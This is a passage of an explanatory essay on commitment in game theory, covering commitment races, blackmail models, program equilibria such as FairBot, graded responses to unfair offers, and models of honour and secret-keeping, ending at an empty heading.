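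Schmied also has to explain why a committed person would follow through. The traveller at the cash machine believes that paying is irrational, and nobody is forcing him. Schmied compares the commitment to telling yourself in the evening to get up early, which can get you out of bed even if you don't feel like it in the morning. He says a committed person feels that breaking the commitment would betray his past self. If the traveller would feel so ashamed of keeping the money that he would rather lose $1,000, paying is also rational under causal decision theory, and he has become the kind of agent that Schwarz would build. If his shame is weaker, Schmied has to rely on the commitment to move him against his own judgement of what is best. Schmied leaves it as an empirical question how far people can do this when their lives are at stake.

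## Making the rule work among others who also commit

The driver, Omega and the demons all predict what the agent will do, but none of them follows a rule like the agent's. Someone who acts as they would have wished to be committed to act will also meet others who do the same. When two such people meet, each has to choose a policy while the other's is still undecided.

Chicken shows the difficulty when neither driver can see the other's choice before making his own. The payoffs are as follows, with yours first:

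| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| You go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the other driver could predict your policy, you would want to be committed to going straight, just as Alice would want to be committed when her opponent could predict hers. He would then yield, and you would get 1. But he would want the same commitment if he expected you to yield. If you both commit to going straight, you crash and each get −10.

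When neither driver commits, the standard answer in game theory is an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If the other driver goes straight with probability *p*, your expected payoff is −*p* from swerving and (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*, from going straight. These are equal when *p* is 1/10, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver goes straight one time in ten. They crash one time in a hundred, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1. There are also two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, but each driver prefers the one in which they go straight themselves.

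Two updateless drivers who know that they run the same program can do slightly better. Both choose the same probability *p* of not swerving, so each has an expected payoff of −10*p*². This is highest at *p* = 0, so both swerve. The reasoning fails if the drivers are different people with different beliefs about each other.

### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) considers agents who choose how soon to commit and who care only about the consequences of their choices, not about whether someone created their situation out of malice. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. The agent who commits first can take most of the gains, so each has a reason to commit early, before thinking carefully about which commitment would be wise.

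A commitment comes "first" here if the other agent already knows about it when making its own, regardless of which is made earlier in time. If you can work out today that a stranger will be committed to going straight next year, and he knows nothing about you, his commitment comes first.

Adopting a general pre-commitment is an extreme move in this race because becoming updateless is, as Kokotajlo puts it, "like making a bunch of commitments all at once". When he first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he now says he is glad he couldn't actually commit to anything at the time.

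Even parties who commit only to resisting bullies can end up fighting each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One measures fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, they go to war because they disagree about what is fair.

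The two standards can lead to different splits. Suppose Ann and Ben can share $100, but Ann has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets $50. The other standard divides the money in proportion to the most each could get, which is $50 for Ann and $100 for Ben, so Ann gets about $33.33 and Ben about $66.67. If Ann has committed to the Nash solution and Ben to the other standard, their claims add up to $116.67, and each will regard the other as a bully.

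One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and commit to something better. Kokotajlo replies that they would all gain by learning more before committing, but each can gain by committing a little sooner. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that they do happen, especially where there is no government, and that people can rarely take on a lifelong commitment at will, whereas a program could do so by altering its code.

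### Who commits first in blackmail

The same dispute had arisen in 2010 over a model of blackmail. In *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a countess who has had an affair with a baron. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100. If she pays him to keep quiet, she loses 10 and he gains 10. The baron chooses one of four tactics, and the countess then chooses her best reply to it.

| The baron's tactic | The countess's best reply | He gets | She gets |
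|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent whatever she does | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The baron chooses the last tactic, blackmail. The countess pays, so he never has to reveal anything, and it doesn't matter how badly carrying out the threat would hurt him.

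This works only if the countess takes the baron's tactic as fixed while he treats her reply as determined by his tactic. Armstrong, presenting a model of Yudkowsky's, reports that Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Omega has the same advantage in Newcomb's problem. Two people can't both have it over each other, because each would have to be right in thinking that the other takes his or her choice as given.

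Commenters disagreed about why the baron should have the advantage. One asked why the countess couldn't have committed never to respond to blackmail, or use general pre-commitment and act on whatever commitment now seems best in retrospect. A baron who knew this about her would expect −100 from threatening her and would leave her alone. Another replied that whoever commits first wins, because a baron who has already committed will carry out his threat whatever she resolves afterwards. A third denied that anyone commits "first", since an agent's source code already determines what it will do in every case.

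The timing of a resolution about one particular threat matters, because a person can make it only after foreseeing the threat. If the countess had a general commitment before she met the baron, she doesn't have to rush to commit before he threatens her. But the baron may also have had a general commitment before they met, to threaten everyone who has a secret. Then neither gives way, and both lose 100.

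The countess's best policy therefore depends on the barons she faces. If she would pay, every baron threatens her and she loses 10. If she would refuse, barons who can read her policy leave her alone, but she loses 100 to any baron who makes threats regardless of how his target will respond. Refusing is the better policy if fewer than one baron in ten is of this second kind.

The commenter who first raised her commitment proposed an exception for such barons. She would pay a baron who would threaten even someone certain to refuse, unless he had made himself that way to benefit from the exception. This would avoid many pointless losses, but she would have to know how each baron came to be the way he is.

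### Whether updatelessness ends the race

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues that updateless agents still face the trade-off that Alice faced over crazy drivers, even though they may seem to have no reason to race. An agent that responds to others' commitments gives them a reason to commit, but ignoring those commitments risks a crash.

Which policy is better depends on the agent's starting beliefs, and two agents can both choose badly. Suppose you think the other driver will, with probability *q*, read your policy and choose his best reply, and will otherwise go straight regardless. A policy of going straight whatever you learn is worth *q* − 10(1 − *q*). A policy of swerving when you learn that he is committed is worth −1, because a driver who reads it will commit to going straight and one who doesn't will go straight anyway. Going straight is therefore the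 better policy if *q* is above 9/11, or about 0.82. Two updateless drivers who both start with *q* = 0.9 will both go straight and get −10, though each expected −0.1. If they had started with *q* = 0.8, both would have been willing to swerve.

Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents still respond to news as their earlier selves would have wanted, so information can't normally hurt them. Soto agreed, but replied that this leaves open which responses the earlier self should want. No rule determines this for all starting beliefs, and agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

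Another commenter doubted that updateless agents could race at all because, as in the 2010 argument about source code, an agent that calculates its decision only discovers what it was always going to decide. Soto replied that neither agent knows the answer in advance, and that while they are still calculating, each may believe that thinking less and settling on an aggressive policy will make the other yield.

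Another suggestion was that an agent should be updateless about its observations but take account of everything it has calculated. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it would not commit hastily. Soto doubted that observation and calculation can be cleanly separated. Even if they can, an agent that adopts this rule can't be sure that others will, and those that don't may exploit it.

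Soto also disputed the idea that very intelligent agents will find a way to coordinate. Greater intelligence helps an agent beat a human at Go, but not a copy of itself. In bargaining, as agents get better at reaching agreement, they also get better at tricking each other. Soto allowed that practical measures suited to the agents we expect might make the problem very small. But he claimed that no theory removes it for every possible set of beliefs, and the Chicken figures support this.

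### Commitments that refer to each other

Both drivers could avoid the crash if each could make a commitment that depends on the other's. Such conditional commitments are common. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that a legal contract is one, because each party undertakes to honour it on condition that the other does. A shop's promise to match its competitors' prices is another. If every shop makes this promise, none can win customers by undercutting the others, so they can all charge the monopoly price.

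A contract works because both parties sign one document and a court can enforce it. Without a court, "I cooperate if you do" can be circular. If two people both say it, they keep their commitments whether they both cooperate or both defect. Some pairs of commitments can't both be kept. If Alice commits to cooperate exactly when Bob does, and Bob commits to cooperate exactly when Alice does not, no combination of acts satisfies both commitments.

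Computer programs can make such commitments precise. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, looked for combinations of acts consistent with all of a set of programs that depend on one another. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that there may be several such combinations or none, so this method doesn't always determine what a program should do. Letting each program simulate the other doesn't help by itself, because the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end.

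Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, avoided the circle by having programs compare texts. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing an act. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In this example, both players submit the same program: if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect.

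The texts match, so both cooperate and get 2. If one player submits a different program, the texts differ, so the original program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium, an equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. The reasoning is not circular, because a program can check whether two texts match without computing what either program will do.

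Tennenholtz extended the method to any game with finitely many players and options. Each player has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest the others can force on him when he responds as well as possible. The others can submit programs that hold him to that minimum if he submits a different text. Such programs can support any outcome that the players' strategies can produce and that gives each player at least his minimum. Game theorists already knew similar results, called folk theorems, for repeated games, but Tennenholtz's result holds for a game played once.

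In Chicken, however, this solves only part of the problem. By going straight, one driver can hold the other to a payoff of at most −1. Program equilibria therefore include one where both swerve, one where only he swerves, and one where only you swerve. If you submit the program that favours you and he submits the one that favours him, the texts differ, so each program punishes the other driver by going straight, and you crash.

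### Recognising a program that differs slightly

Requiring an exact text match is very strict. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change how it runs, is enough to make the other defect against it. Barasz and colleagues call Tennenholtz's program CliqueBot and say a population of such programs would resemble a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of acceptable texts, but would have to decide in advance whom to trust and would leave out any unforeseen partner.

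Barasz and colleagues therefore studied FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also be used to reason about programs. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true.

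It is less obvious what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot, since each would cooperate only on finding a proof about the other. The answer comes from Löb's theorem. This concerns statements of the form "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true". Whenever Peano arithmetic can prove such a statement, the theorem says, it can also prove *P* itself. Vladimir Slepnev first applied it to FairBot, and the argument has four steps:

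1. Each FairBot is built so that, if there is a proof that the other one cooperates, it cooperates.
2. If there were a proof that both cooperate, there would be a proof about each of them separately, so both would cooperate.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove step 2, because it follows from how the programs work. Taking *P* to be "both cooperate", it can therefore prove that if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true.
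4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

Neither program has to assume that the other will cooperate, but the result depends on what each one does when it finds no proof. If each program instead cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects, the same four steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that both will defect. Two such programs do worse than two FairBots, even though trusting everyone until proved wrong seems more generous.

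The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms. Real programs have limited time, so a practical FairBot would search only for proofs up to some length. Barasz and colleagues say that the result still holds if the limit is high enough, and Critch developed a version of Löb's theorem for such limited agents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives FairBot's cooperation and checks that a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium.

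Simulation can also work if the chain of simulations is certain to stop. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. If the probability is 5%, two such programs will run about 20 levels of simulation on average before one cooperates outright. Each level then copies the one below, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the other player's last move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), favour programs of this type because such programs respond the same way to any two opponents that act alike.

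FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, even though FairBot would gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault. They point out that a cold virus can be seen as a CooperateBot, because it could mutate into something worse but doesn't, and nobody thinks they owe it a favour. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself, but it exploits CooperateBot, which an honourable player might refuse to do.

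No program is best against every opponent, for the same reason that no policy is best in every possible world. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector.

### Contracts that mention other contracts

Legal contracts raise the problem in its original form, because people may want the terms of their contract to depend on the terms of other people's contracts. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, say that several papers on this subject avoid an infinite regress by restricting which contracts people may write. Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, instead used Gödel coding, a method from mathematical logic. It assigns a number to every text in a formal language, so that a statement about a text becomes a statement about its number.

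In their model, each contract is a function that takes the numbers of all the other contracts and returns an act. The function must be definable, which means that someone can state in the formal language exactly which numbers lead to which acts. "I cooperate if you do" fails this requirement as it stands, because it refers to an act that is not yet determined. "I cooperate if the number of your contract has this property" passes if the property is definable. It avoids the circularity because the other contract's number doesn't depend on what anyone does. Being definable is a weaker requirement than being computable. For some definable properties, no program can check every case, so a court might have a clear contract and no method for applying it.

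Peters and Szentes prove a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's for cases where everyone knows everyone's payoffs. They also consider people with private information, such as what a house is worth to them. In those cases, contracts of this type can in general support fewer outcomes than a central planner who designed the whole arrangement could.

All these results require one party to read the other far better than people normally can:

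| Result | What one party must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Tennenholtz | Read the other's exact text and compare it with its own |
| Barasz and colleagues | Read the other's code and prove things about how it will behave |
| Oesterheld | Run the other's program, including its simulations |
| Peters and Szentes | Know the exact code of every other contract, though not the private information behind it |

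Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code notably artificial, and warn against applying their theorems directly to people. A rough calculation suggests how often parties can misjudge each other before conditional cooperation stops being worthwhile. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, each party recognises a conditional cooperator with probability *r* and mistakes a defector for one with probability 1 − *r*. Two conditional cooperators then each expect a payoff of 1 + *r*, while someone who always defects against a conditional cooperator expects 3 − 2*r*. Conditional cooperation is worth more if *r* is above two-thirds. This is close to the 65% accuracy at which the functional agents in Topper's simulation, which used payoffs in the same proportions, began to cooperate.

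So cooperation doesn't require agents to read each other perfectly, even though the theorems assume they do. But two-thirds is a high standard for a single meeting between strangers, particularly since anyone who plans to defect will try to look like a cooperator.

### Answering an unfair offer

Some commitments work even when the person making them doesn't know what the other party is thinking. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to divide $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A proposer who knows she will accept any positive offer will give her $1. If she refuses everything below $5, he has a reason to offer $5, but she gets nothing when he offers $4, even if he thought that was fair.

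Yudkowsky's solution is to accept unfair offers with a probability low enough that the proposer can't gain by making them. If the proposer offers $4 of $10 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, the amount he would get by offering a fair split.

| Offer | The proposer keeps | She accepts with probability just under | She expects about |
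|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 1 (she always accepts) | $5.00 |
| $4 | $6 | 5/6 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 5/7 | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 5/8 | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9 | $0.56 |

The responder's probability of accepting should fall a little further below the limit as offers get worse, so that the proposer expects less the more unfair his offer is. For example, if she accepts $4 with probability 0.82 and $3 with probability 0.69, he expects about $4.92 from offering $4 and $4.83 from offering $3.

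This response also removes the proposer's reason to commit first, provided he learns of her policy in time. If he binds himself to offering $4 whatever she does, she accepts with the same probability as before, so he still expects less than $5. If he has already committed, they usually still reach a deal, whereas a responder who never gives way would leave them both with nothing.

The countess can treat blackmail in the same way. If she pays with a probability just under 10/11, the baron gains 10 about ten times in eleven and loses 100 the other time, so he expects slightly less than 0. Each threat he makes anyway costs her about 18 on average, compared with 10 if she always pays and 100 if she always refuses. This policy is better than always paying if fewer than about 55% of barons make threats regardless of her policy, whereas the threshold for always refusing was 10%.

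The graded response removes the need to know the baron's intentions, but she does need to know what the outcomes are worth to him. If he would lose only 20 from the scandal, she must pay with a probability below 2/3, and paying 10 times in 11 would make blackmail profitable. He therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much the scandal would hurt him. If she knows nothing about his payoffs, refusing outright is safer. She must also be someone who will actually refuse when chance requires it, even though she will then lose 100 by refusing and would lose only 10 by paying.

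### Disagreement about what is fair

The graded response assumes a standard of fairness, but the parties may not share one. Suppose Ben offers Ann $33.33 of the $100 and keeps $66.67, as his standard recommends. Her standard gives him only $50, so she accepts with a probability just under 3/4. He then expects slightly less than $50, and she expects about $25. On average, they lose about a quarter of the money. Neither of them intended this, though it is far better than the war that Kokotajlo described.

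Ben could avoid it by offering $50, which would earn him slightly more. But if people always gave way to the other side's standard, everyone would have a reason to adopt a greedy one. In the ultimatum game, a responder who claimed that $8 was her fair share would accept an equal split with a probability just under 2/5. The proposer would then do best to give her $8. To protect himself, he needs a graded policy too. He could offer her $8 with a probability just under 5/8, and otherwise offer so little that she refuses. She would then expect less than $5, so she would gain nothing by being greedy.

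If both sides do this, neither can gain by distorting its standard, but an honest disagreement leaves them both worse off. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help, because Ann and Ben could understand each other's standards perfectly and still disagree. Soto asks why holding to your own idea of fairness should persuade the other person, who might instead punish any idea too far from his own. Barasz and colleagues also leave this question open. In games with more than one good outcome, programs like FairBot turn the game into a bargaining problem without showing how to solve it. When three parties must agree by majority on how to divide a prize, even who bargains with whom is unresolved.

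A compulsory waiting period might prevent some clashes. Commitments would become binding only after a delay, during which each party could see the others' commitments and withdraw its own. Each party might then wait for the others to withdraw first, and someone would have to enforce the delay.

Work since 2025 has mostly tried to limit the damage from disagreement. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could escape the race by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The remaining claim is that, if both sides do race, the proposed method can stop a small conflict between their commitments from becoming a disaster. That would help Ann and Ben only if their claims were already close.

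In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how a conflict plays out that leave every party at least as well off as before, whatever they would have done. For example, two drivers might instruct their programs to choose as they would have anyway, but to stop just short of each other whenever they would have crashed. Neither driver has to accept the other's standard of fairness. But the programs must still choose as if they could crash, because a driver who no longer fears a crash has more reason to go straight.

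## Modelling honour as keeping a secret

A program like FairBot reads its partner's code before deciding whether to cooperate, but a friend with a secret has to go by your face, your manner and what she knows of your past. Once she has told you, you could sell the secret without her finding out. For honour to solve this problem, she must be able to recognise it in you beforehand, and it must still stop you from selling the secret when she can't see what you do. Honour could do this as a taste, a constraint or a policy. These are easy to confuse because all three would lead you to keep the secret when the bribe is small.

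### Raising the bribe

Honour may simply be a taste. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, pointed out that a blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but a reputation for blushing can be a great advantage in dealings that require trust. In his model, people have the tastes that help them commit to acts that will later seem unattractive. A conscience is such a taste. Suppose selling a secret would make you feel as bad as losing $50. You would keep it if a buyer offered $30, because you would prefer a clear conscience to the money, but you would sell it for $60. His book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) extended the idea to guilt, anger and other emotions that show in the face.

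Honour may instead be a constraint, which removes some options from consideration. David Gauthier took this view of cooperation in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His "constrained maximiser" pursues her own interests, except that she keeps a fair agreement with anyone she expects to keep it too, even when she would gain by cheating. Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, use chess to explain how a constraint differs from a reason. A player who has already moved her king may not castle, even if castling would save her queen. The rule excludes castling from the moves she can consider, rather than outweighing the value of the queen. They also compare two places where dumping chemicals in a river costs $1,000. In one, the payment is a fine for breaking the law, and in the other it is a fee that anyone may choose to pay. In Frank's model, a guilty conscience works like the fee,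 because a person can choose to cheat and accept the guilt.

A constraint can allow exceptions without letting you break it whenever you would gain enough. Schwenkler and Bierson note that a rule against taking other people's property might let you take it to feed a starving child, but not because you badly want it. A constraint on secrets could likewise let you reveal one to save a life but forbid you to sell one for any sum of money.

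Under general pre-commitment, honour is a policy that specifies a response to every offer. The policy can produce the same behaviour as a taste or a constraint, so the table shows only one possible version.

| Offer for the secret | Taste, with guilt worth $50 | Constraint against selling | Policy of selling only for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| $60 | Sell | Keep | Keep |
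| $1 million | Sell | Keep | Sell |

Whether your best policy includes a price at which you would sell the secret depends on how your friend would respond to that policy. Suppose she gains 10 from confiding in you if you keep her secret and loses 40 if you sell it. You would sell only for a million dollars, and a buyer offers that much for one secret in a thousand. She then expects 9.95 from confiding (0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 40), so she would confide in you even if she could read your policy perfectly. Judged by your own interests, this policy is better than never selling, because she would still confide in you and you would very occasionally get a million dollars.

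However, your friend may be able to choose whom to confide in, and she would rather have the full 10 from someone who has no price. She may also know that hers is the one secret in a thousand that a buyer would want that badly, in which case she won't tell it to anyone who would sell it. A person with a price can therefore expect to hear plenty of secrets, but few of the most valuable ones.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 for a commitment that holds at any stakes, defending a saying he attributed to the philosopher Fichte, who would not break his word even to save humanity. If others could guess that you would lie when the fate of the world was at stake, they would stop believing you then. His everyday model is the Catholic priest who never reveals a confession. A killer may confess to a priest, who can then try to talk him out of killing again, but he will avoid a psychiatrist who might make an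 exception. In the discussion under MinibearRex's (2012) repost of *Prices or Bindings?*, one commenter put this in terms of policies. The commenter argued that if a sufficiently rational person told you in confidence of a plan to wipe out humanity, keeping your word would be your best chance of stopping him. Somebody who had never heard of updateless decision theory, the commenter added, might reason in much the same way and call it honour.

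### When keeping secrets pays

Suppose that having someone's trust is worth *b* to you, and that betraying it would bring you a further *t*. Others judge your character correctly with probability *r*, whichever kind of person you are. An honourable person receives a confidence with probability *r* and gains *b* from it, so she expects *rb*. A dishonourable person receives one only when the confider misjudges him, and then gains *b* + *t*, so he expects (1 − *r*)(*b* + *t*). Honour pays when

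*r* > (*b* + *t*) / (2*b* + *t*)

| Gain from betrayal, *t*, when trust is worth 10 | Accuracy above which honour pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 30 | 80% |
| 90 | 91% |
| 990 | 99% |

Yudkowsky claimed that the logic of keeping one's word has the same structure when the stakes double. This holds in the formula if *b* and *t* double together, since *b* = 20 and *t* = 10 also give 60%. If only the bribe grows, the accuracy that honour requires rises towards certainty. In his own examples both grow, because the value to a person of hearing about a plot to destroy the world is as large as the stakes. With most bribes, only *b* grows. For example, a newspaper's interest in your friend may raise the bribe, but it doesn't make her company worth more to you.

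Your friend gains 10 if you keep the secret and loses 40 if you don't, so she should confide in you only if she is more than 80% confident that you will keep it (10 × 0.8 = 40 × 0.2). If half of all people are honourable, her confidence in someone who looks honourable equals her accuracy *r*. At 75% accuracy, she should not confide in anyone, although being honourable would already be worthwhile at *t* = 5 if she did. At 85%, she can confide in people who look honourable.

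Whether she should trust someone also depends on how common honour is. If only a fifth of people were honourable, she would need an accuracy of about 94% before she trusted anybody. At 85% accuracy, she should confide only in people who look honourable if between about 41% and 96% of people are honourable. Above 96%, even someone who looks dishonourable is more than 80% likely to keep her secret, so she should confide in everyone. A cheat then gets *b* + *t* every time and an honourable person gets only *b*. In this model, honour can be widespread but can't eliminate dishonour, because people stop checking for honour when nearly everyone has it.

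Gauthier's own threshold is stricter. He described people as "translucent", meaning that others can judge their character better than by guessing but not with certainty. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, *q* the chance that a cheat exploits a constrained maximiser when they meet, and *h* the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, which pays 2 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects. A constrained maximiser expects 1 + *hp* − (1 − *h*)*q*, and a cheat expects 1 + 2*hq*. The constraint pays when

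*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *h*)/*h*

If nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, each one needs to be a little more than twice as likely to find a cooperative partner as to be fooled by a cheat. If half of people are constrained maximisers, the ratio has to be above 3, and if a fifth are, it has to be above 6.

The condition for keeping secrets has the same form, *r*/(1 − *r*) > (*b* + *t*)/*b*. The right-hand side is what a cheat gains from someone's trust, divided by what an honourable person gains from it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this ratio is 2, which is the first term of Gauthier's condition. Gauthier adds a second term because a constrained maximiser can herself be cheated. Only the confider runs that risk when a secret is shared. Given the same temptation, honour is therefore worthwhile at a lower accuracy in keeping secrets than in exchanges where both sides can cheat.

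### Betrayals that nobody discovers

Neither calculation includes future dealings that the keeper could lose by telling the secret. In the older defence of promise-keeping, Thomas Hobbes and David Hume both argued that nobody will deal again with a person who breaks his word. Hobbes was answering a character he called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement once the other side has done its part. Someone who has just heard a secret is in the same position, because the other person has already done their part by telling it.

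In *Covenants and reputations*, Vanderschraaf (2007) worked out when that defence succeeds. In his model, members of a community meet in pairs, and each can keep an agreement, double-cross the other or refuse to deal. If both keep the agreement, each gets 1. A double-crosser gets 1 + *g* if the other keeps the agreement, and a refusal leaves both with 0. Everyone deals only with people who have a clean record. Suppose the whole community learns of a double-cross with probability *d*, each person has a partner in every round, and each values the next round at a fraction *w* of the present one. Keeping agreements is then an equilibrium if *w* is at least *g*/(*g* + *d*).

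With *g* = 1, people need only value the next round half as much as the present one if every double-cross is discovered. If one in ten is discovered, *w* has to be at least 0.91, and if one in a hundred is, 0.99. If none is, *w* would have to be 1, which is impossible for anyone who discounts the future at all. When you sell a secret quietly, *d* is close to zero, so you have almost no reason to fear losing your reputation.

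Gossip is a poor substitute for public announcement. Vanderschraaf ran simulations on a grid of 2,500 cells, 70% of them occupied, in which half the players were honest and half were cheats. Players learned about one another only from experience and by exchanging blacklists. Cheats who double-crossed everyone and kept truthful blacklists did badly. He then had the cheats double-cross only a third of the time, at random, and add their victims' names to their own blacklists. These cheats earned more on average than the honest players throughout 500 rounds. When three-quarters of the players were honest, however, the honest players overtook the cheats during a longer run.

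A person who sells secrets has the same opportunity to lie about his victim, for instance by saying she told half the town herself. Reputation still matters, because people who have seen you keep small confidences will judge you more accurately, which raises *r*. But reputation can't give you a reason to keep this secret if nobody will ever connect you with the sale. A taste, a constraint or a policy can give you one, because none of them depends on your being found out.

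### Pierre's excuse

White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* describes Pierre, whose friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to let this one out sooner or later. Telling it today would make him popular with the people he is with, so he decides he may as well.

Almost everybody thinks that Pierre should keep the secret, even though his arithmetic is correct as far as it goes. Suppose he minds the betrayal as much as his friend does, so that he loses 40 units of utility no matter when it happens, and that he would gain 5 by telling now. If he thinks he will eventually tell with probability *k*, he expects to lose 40*k* by staying silent and 35 by telling now. By this calculation, he should tell now if *k* is above 0.875.

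People can't simply ignore what they know about their own weaknesses. White contrasts Pierre with someone who would like to ring his mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel if he does, and who may reasonably email her instead. His reason for emailing, to avoid hurting her, is also a reason for wanting to make a kind call. Pierre's reason for telling the secret is his popularity, which he would have to give up if he were a loyal friend. White concludes that expecting to fail may justify limiting the damage, but not pursuing something that good conduct would have required you to give up. White thinks Pierre might be permitted to tell the secret now if he expected to blurt it out later, when it would do his friend much more harm.

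According to Schwenkler and Bierson, Pierre mistakes a constraint for a reason. He treats the breach of trust as a bad result, to be brought about with as little loss as possible if he can't avoid it, when the rule against it was supposed to exclude telling the secret from his options. The fact that he will probably break the rule later is not in itself a reason to break it today.

This explanation suits someone whose honour is a constraint. If honour is only a taste, Pierre's reasoning is sound and his fault is that the taste is too weak. Under general pre-commitment, he is at fault for a different reason. His friend confided in him because she expected him to keep the secret for good, and a policy of telling as soon as he expects to tell eventually would have deterred her just as much as a policy of telling at once. But this verdict depends on treating his later silence as part of a policy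 he can choose now. Pierre instead predicts his own lapse as he would a stranger's, which is how Schwarz thinks people should regard their later choices. If he can't keep the secret, he could at least have warned his friend before she told him.

### The honourable player and timeless decision theory

Suppose an honourable player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if and only if the other player will. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory gives a slightly different rule, which is to cooperate if and only if the other player's cooperation depends on one's own.

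In an online discussion of whether the theory amounts to honour, one participant at first argued that it doesn't, because a timeless agent that predicts its opponent will cooperate out of honour will defect and take the gain. The participant withdrew this argument after others pointed out that the honourable opponent is also making a prediction. An opponent who cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors is like Omega in Newcomb's problem, so a timeless agent cooperates with that opponent, just as it takes only one box from Omega.

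With the payoffs used above, this holds if the honourable opponent predicts well enough. If he predicts correctly with probability *r*, cooperating against him yields 2*r* on average and defecting yields 3(1 − *r*) + *r*, or 3 − 2*r*. Cooperating is therefore better if *r* is above 75%. With perfect prediction, the two kinds of player behave as follows.

| The other player | An honourable player | A timeless agent |
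|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Defects and gets 1 | Defects and gets 1 |
| Always cooperates | Cooperates and gets 2 | Defects and gets 3 |
| Is honourable | Gets 2 or 1, since both outcomes fit the rule | Cooperates and gets 2 |
| Is a timeless agent | Cooperates and gets 2 | Cooperates and gets 2 |

Two honourable players need something else, such as FairBot's proof search, to settle which outcome they reach. Honourable players differ most clearly from timeless agents in refusing to exploit someone who cooperates with everyone.

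The same difference arises with secrets. A very trusting man might tell his secrets to anybody who sits next to him on a train. He would confide in you no matter what sort of person you were, so a policy of betraying people like him wouldn't stop them from confiding in you. If you care only about your own interests, general pre-commitment recommends selling his secrets. An honourable person would keep them, and most people would think it especially shameful not to.

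Suppose you can't tell which people would confide in anyone. With *b* = 10, *t* = 5 and *r* = 0.75, keeping every secret is better than selling every secret as long as such people make up less than about 43% of confiders. But if you can identify them, the most profitable policy is to sell only their secrets. A defender of the rule can reply that a person who robs the trusting will look different to everybody else, or that you care about the man on the train. The first reply depends on how finely others can read you, and the second adds a value that isn't part of the rule.

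### Whether people can recognise a cooperator

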